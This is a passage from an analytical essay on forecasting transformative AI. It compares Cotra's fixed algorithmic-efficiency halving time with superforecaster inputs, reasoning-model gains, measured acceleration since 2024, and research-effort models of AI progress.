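Cotra's rate looks less unusual beside other forecasts from the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made predictions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with their answers.

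One question asked how much more efficient training an image classifier would be than training AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. If E is the median forecast of that efficiency gain, the halving time over the six years between the two dates is

h = 6 / log₂(E₂₀₃₀ / E₂₀₂₄)

The superforecasters' answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years, or an expected gain of about 13-fold between 2024 and 2030. This was faster than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years, though she had lengthened her figures to allow for a harder task than recognising images. It was slower than Epoch AI's estimate of nine months from past image classifiers, but the wide interval around that estimate includes 1.6 years.

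In their written arguments, the teams disagreed widely about the trend. Those who extrapolated it forecast fast progress. Others expected it to slow, because researchers were concentrating on large models rather than efficient ones, or because training a good classifier must take some minimum amount of computation. Some noted that past improvements had been "lumpy". Researchers might also not bother to improve efficiency on such an old task, and a lack of progress for that reason would not be evidence about the methods used in the most capable systems.

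With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 20% that the necessary compute would be available by 2050, down from 46%. Its median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress would have made the date earlier, but other inputs outweighed it. They expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, where Cotra had used 2 to 2.5 years, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Hadshar also tried lengthening the superforecasters' algorithmic halving time to 2.7 years, to copy Cotra's adjustment for harder tasks. This hardly changed the results, probably partly because Cotra limited total improvement.

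The tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimates had already exceeded this in 2023. In a comment on his report card, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by that measure, but much closer than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra to later estimates of algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least, but further off on spending, which mattered more to the result.

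The superforecasters did not accept her model. They put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, although the model gave about 35% with their own inputs. Their definition of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year.

### Reasoning models as a candidate shift

The clearest candidate for a paradigm shift since 2020 is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024. Developers make one by using reinforcement learning to train an ordinary language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Its performance depends on both how much compute went into training it and how long it works on each question.

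Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much additional training compute would have had the same effect. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a score from compute. They then assumed that o1 was a version of GPT-4o with reasoning training, and used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score. Dividing this by GPT-4o's own training compute gives the compute-equivalent gain:

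gain = compute at which the curve reaches o1's score / compute used to train GPT-4o

The gain was about 9× on difficult science questions. For other models and for two sets of mathematics problems, it ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

A tenfold gain equals 3.3 halvings, which would take a little over two years at eight months per halving, or more than six years at Cotra's fastest rate. Ho and Berg think the tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Estimates of the transformer's gain range from about 7× to 77×, so which gain is larger depends on which estimate is right.

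Part of the tenfold gain comes from moving computation from training to use. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was mainly the older one with reasoning training. They attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking. If the total is tenfold, each half is a factor of about 3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. A halving time for training compute includes the gain from those extra tokens but not the compute used to generate them.

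The estimate also relies on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. Its fitted curve mixes the effect of compute with that of other improvements between successive GPT models, which could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

The gain also varies with the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics but barely better at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Computers can check answers in mathematics, which makes it easy to reward success in training. Forecasters who assume a transformative model would benefit tenfold are therefore assuming that its tasks resemble mathematics more than creative writing.

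### The acceleration of 2024

If reasoning had brought a single tenfold gain, progress should have jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern against others by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier AI models, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the comparison.

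Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish the current rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have focused their reinforcement learning.

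One of the three is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15, and describes the figures from before 2023 as highly uncertain. The change in slope comes five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. Reasoning models could still be the cause, since two fitted lines need not meet at the date of a release, but the gap means there could be other causes.

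A faster-rising index doesn't translate directly into a halving time. Suppose that before the bend, physical compute grew 3.6× a year and algorithms improved 3× a year, together raising the index by 8 points a year. If compute kept growing at the same rate and each point still took the same increase in effective compute, a rise of 15 points a year would require algorithms to improve about 24× a year. The halving time would fall from about eight months to less than three, because the whole increase would have to come from algorithms.

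This calculation assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each interval depends on the modelling assumptions, so another reasonable scale could show a larger or smaller acceleration. The calculation also counts any gains from the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer as algorithmic progress.

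METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete scale. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses METR's revised figures from early 2026 and puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. Epoch AI had found a smaller acceleration of 40% in the same measure, starting in October 2024. METR's tasks mostly involve programming, so they may show faster progress than a broader selection would.

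*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that this progress required almost no extra compute, because companies' compute grew no faster than before. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings would, a difference that would take another two years to make up at the old pace. Its author expects the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it quickly without adding much to the total, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up much of the compute budget. A commenter thought the slowdown was already visible in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If this explanation is right, the short halving times of 2024 and 2025 reflect the early growth of one method and would be a poor basis for a projection to 2040.

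Later evidence hasn't settled this. Globaia reports that METR's measurements had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers those above 16 hours less reliable, so it is no longer clear from this measure whether progress has slowed. Globaia also describes a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and included unreleased models, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

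A faster pace also doesn't show what caused it. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) explains that estimating how much AI has contributed to its own development requires separate estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed. Estimating a halving time from the index requires the same separation.

### A kink or a paradigm shift

Alexander describes the 2024 change as a kink in the time-horizon trend. On Astral Codex Ten, he calls it interesting but not on the scale of the paradigm-breaking insight he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. He also doubts that it explains much of the error in Cotra's forecast, because it affected a quantity her model did not track and was probably too small to matter across about twelve orders of magnitude. His point about size holds if the change was a one-off tenfold gain, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve. It is weaker if Epoch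 AI's two lines are right, because the gain from a slope two to three times steeper grows every year the slope lasts.

Ho and Berg, by contrast, describe reasoning as "more of a general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements made after initial training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and lists long reasoning among the changes that are not efficiency gains. On that view, it is a mistake to ask how much training compute reasoning replaces, because reasoning let models do things that larger models of the old kind would not have done.

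A rough check using OpenAI's models suggests that it makes sense to express o1's advantage over GPT-4o as a multiple of compute, at least on average across many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training but probably used considerably more compute than GPT-4o. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored about 130, GPT-4.5 about 137 and o1 about 142. With more compute and whatever else OpenAI improved, GPT-4.5 therefore achieved more than half of o1's gain over GPT-4o.

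The multiple is less meaningful for the stronger reasoning models that followed. GPT-5 scored 150, so matching it without reasoning would take a training run far larger than GPT-4.5's. Ho and Berg note that there may not be enough text for runs many orders of magnitude larger, in which case the estimate would describe a model that nobody could train. The estimate would also assume that the old curve keeps rising at untested scales, an assumption Yudkowsky's argument challenges.

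Reasoning models are still large language models with a further stage of training, so they are a much smaller change than the replacement Byrnes expects. A forecaster in 2020 who had the right average rate could have forecast the date without much error despite a tenfold gain. But a fixed halving time would not have let the forecaster predict when the gain would come, which tasks it would help with, or that progress would continue at a different pace afterwards.

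The absence of a larger shift since 2020 is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's objection. If major ideas arrive at random once every 20 years on average, as in the earlier example, there is a 74% chance of seeing none in six years. If they arrive once a decade, the chance is still 55%. Yudkowsky's prediction, as Alexander describes it, also did not require a shift by now. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find new ones in the meantime. Alexander thinks existing methods are on course to succeed, though they have not yet produced AGI.

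## Forecasting models that replace the fixed rate

Many forecasting models published since 2020 draw the halving time from a range of values or calculate it from the amount of research under way, rather than fixing it at one value. Some still use a constant rate. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, for example, Lu (2026) assumes a fixed number of efficiency doublings a year, but this measure of efficiency covers chips as well as algorithms, and Lu concedes that AI has no agreed pace for such gains.

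### A range of rates

Marius Hobbhahn complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because its rate had a single value. A simple remedy is to give the rate a probability distribution. Epoch AI did this in 2023 in its interactive model, which takes the compute requirement from a method called the Direct Approach. The method uses a scaling law to estimate how much training compute a language model would need before a human judge had to read thousands of tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper or more, to tell its writing from an expert's.

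For algorithms, the model starts from the rate measured for image classifiers, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.24 to 0.78), which is a halving time of nine months (about 5 to 15). It then applies a multiplier to adapt this rate to transformative models. The multiplier's median is about 0.66 in the model's specification, which lengthens the central halving time to about 14 months. Combining the ranges for the rate and the multiplier gives very roughly 6 to 32 months, so Cotra's fastest halving time, two years, is towards the slow end. Epoch AI revised the interval for the base rate twice between July and October 2023.

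The limit on total progress also has a distribution. Its median is about five orders of magnitude and its 80% interval runs from about two to twelve, whereas Cotra's limits ran from two to five. The model flattens the curve with the formula

gain = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the gain there would be without a limit and l is the limit. When v reaches a tenth of the limit, the formula reduces it by only 5%. When v equals the limit, the gain is 63% of it. Algorithms therefore improve at almost full speed until the last order of magnitude, then stop within a few years.

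With these inputs, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI presented this as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its overall view. The early median also reflects a different way of estimating the compute requirement, so it doesn't show the effect of the rate alone.

In each simulation, the rate drawn at the start applies to every later year until the limit takes effect. Because the rate is constant but unknown, uncertainty about the total saving grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, rather than to its square root as it would with rare jumps. Five slow years would be good evidence that a constant rate is low, but weak evidence about a field that advances by one large idea every 20 years.

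### A rate that depends on research effort

A distribution gives no reason why the rate might change. Models of research effort do, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. In the form that Tadepalli applies to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times the research effort makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, each of which researchers can do only once.

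Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If research effort grows at a steady rate g, then R^λ grows at the rate λg, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A. The growth rate of efficiency stays constant only when these two cancel, so

g_A = λg/β

A constant halving time therefore requires research effort to grow exponentially. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

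Tadepalli estimates the growth of research effort from staff numbers at leading AI companies, which rose by about 0.86 log points a year, a factor of e^0.86, or about 2.4. With a return of 1.07, efficiency grows by 1.07 × 0.86 = 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, and the halving time is ln 2/0.92, about nine months. If research effort grew by only 0.2 log points a year, or 22%, efficiency would eventually grow by 0.21 log points a year, giving a halving time of about 3.2 years.

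The halving time would lengthen gradually. Just after workforce growth slows, as many researchers as before are working on problems of the same difficulty, and progress slows only as the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. The table shows the halving time after such a slowdown, calculated from the equation assuming that no work is duplicated (λ = 1).

| Years after the change | Effort still grows 0.86 a year | Effort grows 0.2 a year | Effort stops growing |
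|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 | 9 months | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Total saving in ten years | 9,900× | 36× | 11× |

Tadepalli obtained the return of 1.07 by dividing 0.92 by 0.86, so the nine-month figure is not an independent prediction. The equation contributes the figures in the other columns, which depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that growth rate instead would give a return above 4. The published central estimates he collects range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

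The 0.92 is also uncertain. Tadepalli averages four rates to get it, and three of them are between 0.92 and 1.17 log points a year. The fourth is only 0.09, a halving time of nearly eight years, and it measures the part of the gains in the MIT training experiments that does not depend on scale.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Research effort can also grow because AI systems do some of the work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model and Epoch AI's *GATE* both keep Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement but divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows,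 AI systems take over more of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. The models therefore calculate the halving time instead of taking it as an input.

*GATE* also solves for how to divide investment between chips, research and ordinary capital so that a representative household gets the most valuable consumption over time. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. In an optional component, investors don't know how much compute automation requires and learn as results arrive. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment, which would slow algorithmic progress even if the underlying technology were the same.

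Thomas Kwa describes the AI Futures Project's own model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the model, AI systems first automate coding and later acquire superhuman "research taste", which speeds up research further. One of the model's 33 parameters determines whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and Kwa reports that changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value. A forecaster who uses the model doesn't have to guess a halving time but relies heavily on a parameter that is at least as hard to measure.

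Kwa's simpler version has eight parameters. If AI systems can do a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and effective human labour becomes

L / (1 − f)

where L is the actual workforce. Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model combines this labour with compute in an equation like the one above. Efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, a halving about every five months. The workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and the growth of compute slows as well.

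The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most simulations give an efficiency gain of 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold by 2035, which averages one halving every 5 to 11 months over nine years. So even with nearly all research automated, the halving time usually stays close to its 2026 value or lengthens, because automation mostly compensates for harder problems and slower growth in staff and compute. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI systems did very little of the research before 2025.

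### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. He separates two kinds of improvement that most earlier models combine: efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Combining them implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers, which he finds implausible.

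In his model, research effort cannot exceed either of these amounts:

L + X

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, X is AI labour in human equivalents, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The parameter σ describes how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the lower formula caps research effort at about six times L, however efficient the AI is, because people still have to do the other half. If AI supplies as much labour as people do, the upper formula caps research effort at 2L, however many tasks AI can do. Greater capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding AI labour, so efficiency and capability can't substitute for each other.

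Sustained acceleration requires the returns for both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he considers the data too poor to treat that share as a probability.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between the efficiency rate and those inputs. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The disagreement over halving times therefore affects whether a forecast includes acceleration, as well as its date, although the efficiency rate here is for running models, not training them.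 The result also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Progress that depends on growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues study the same kind of acceleration but define efficiency by training compute, as Cotra did. To estimate how much a gain in efficiency raises an AI system's capability, they assume that capability depends only on the product of efficiency and training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. They estimate from existing data that a 2.7-fold gain in either adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the return to research at about 1, so acceleration requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Reports from Anthropic's engineers imply an increase of at most about 9% per point.

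They acknowledge that this step works only if algorithmic progress is "scale-free", and that the MIT experiments found it is not. If an efficiency gain at fixed compute were worth half as much as the same increase in compute, the threshold would be about 31% instead of 15%. *GATE* has the same weakness, and Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and does not capture differences between scales.

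In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100 and A at 10, capability is 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. Once A reaches 100, capability is 10,000, and better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If developers stopped increasing compute, progress would continue only until algorithms reached the limit of what the existing compute could exploit.

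A forecaster can build a milder version by indexing efficiency to compute instead of to the calendar:

efficiency gain = (growth in physical compute)^γ

Setting γ to 0.81 gives a halving time of eight months when compute grows 3.6× a year, but 2.1 years when it grows 1.5×. The table applies this rule to the earlier gap of 11 orders of magnitude. In the middle row, half of today's yearly gain comes from the passage of time and half from growth in compute.

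| What algorithmic progress follows | Compute grows 3.6× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 years | 17.5 years | 24 years |
| Half time, half compute | 11 years | 23 years | 49 years |
| Compute | 11 years | 34 years | never |

All the rows fit data from a period of steady compute growth equally well. They diverge only when compute growth slows. Any fall in discoveries from having fewer chips for experiments would be an additional effect.

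"Never" is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues, like Barnett, suggest that researchers short of compute would look for methods suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### What adding a jump would require

As their developers describe them, none of these models includes a paradigm shift that arrives at an unpredictable time. The only break in Epoch AI's interactive model is the limit that ends progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson describes capabilities that "increase continuously" with training compute and work on algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, users can adjust "the magnitude of algorithmic breakthroughs" as an input. The overview of *GATE* describes no process that determines when a breakthrough comes.

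The AI Futures Project's model changes regime when AI systems acquire superhuman research taste. This makes them better at research but need not change the kind of system they build. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit, but the exponents stay the same at every level of technology. Kwa's curves are smooth too. He says progress would "hit a wall" only if, among other things, there were no architectural breakthroughs and companies found nothing new to spend resources on. He notes that developers have already scaled up several stages of training as well as inference, and thinks one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going. His forecast seems to rely on new methods appearing often enough to keep the curve smooth.

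Cunningham and colleagues allow for temporary "growth spurts". If training consists of two necessary processes, each taking half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only halve the total, and progress would then stall. They also consider it plausible that AI researchers will be good at measurable optimisation but less good at major breakthroughs. In that case the halving time could shorten for a while without bringing a paradigm shift any closer.

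To add jumps, a forecaster would have to choose how often they come, how large they are and whether they raise or lower the compute requirement. The record contains too few jumps to estimate their frequency even to within a factor of ten. Estimates of their size range from about 7-fold for the transformer to more than ten-trillion-fold for the successor Byrnes expects. The direction is uncertain because a new method can raise the requirement, as the move to long training phases did for Moravec's forecast.

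A forecaster using the research-effort equation must also decide whether a new idea changes δ as well as A. Suppose an idea suddenly raises A 100-fold in Tadepalli's calibration, again with λ = 1. Because a higher A makes further ideas harder to find, the growth rate immediately falls to about 1/74 of its previous value. Efficiency then only doubles over the next five years, and after ten it is about 1% higher than it would have been without the idea. To make the gain last, the forecaster must also raise δ, on the grounds that a new kind of system brings its own supply of easy improvements. The faster progress that followed the first reasoning models would fit a higher δ, but it is a single case, and its cause is still disputed.
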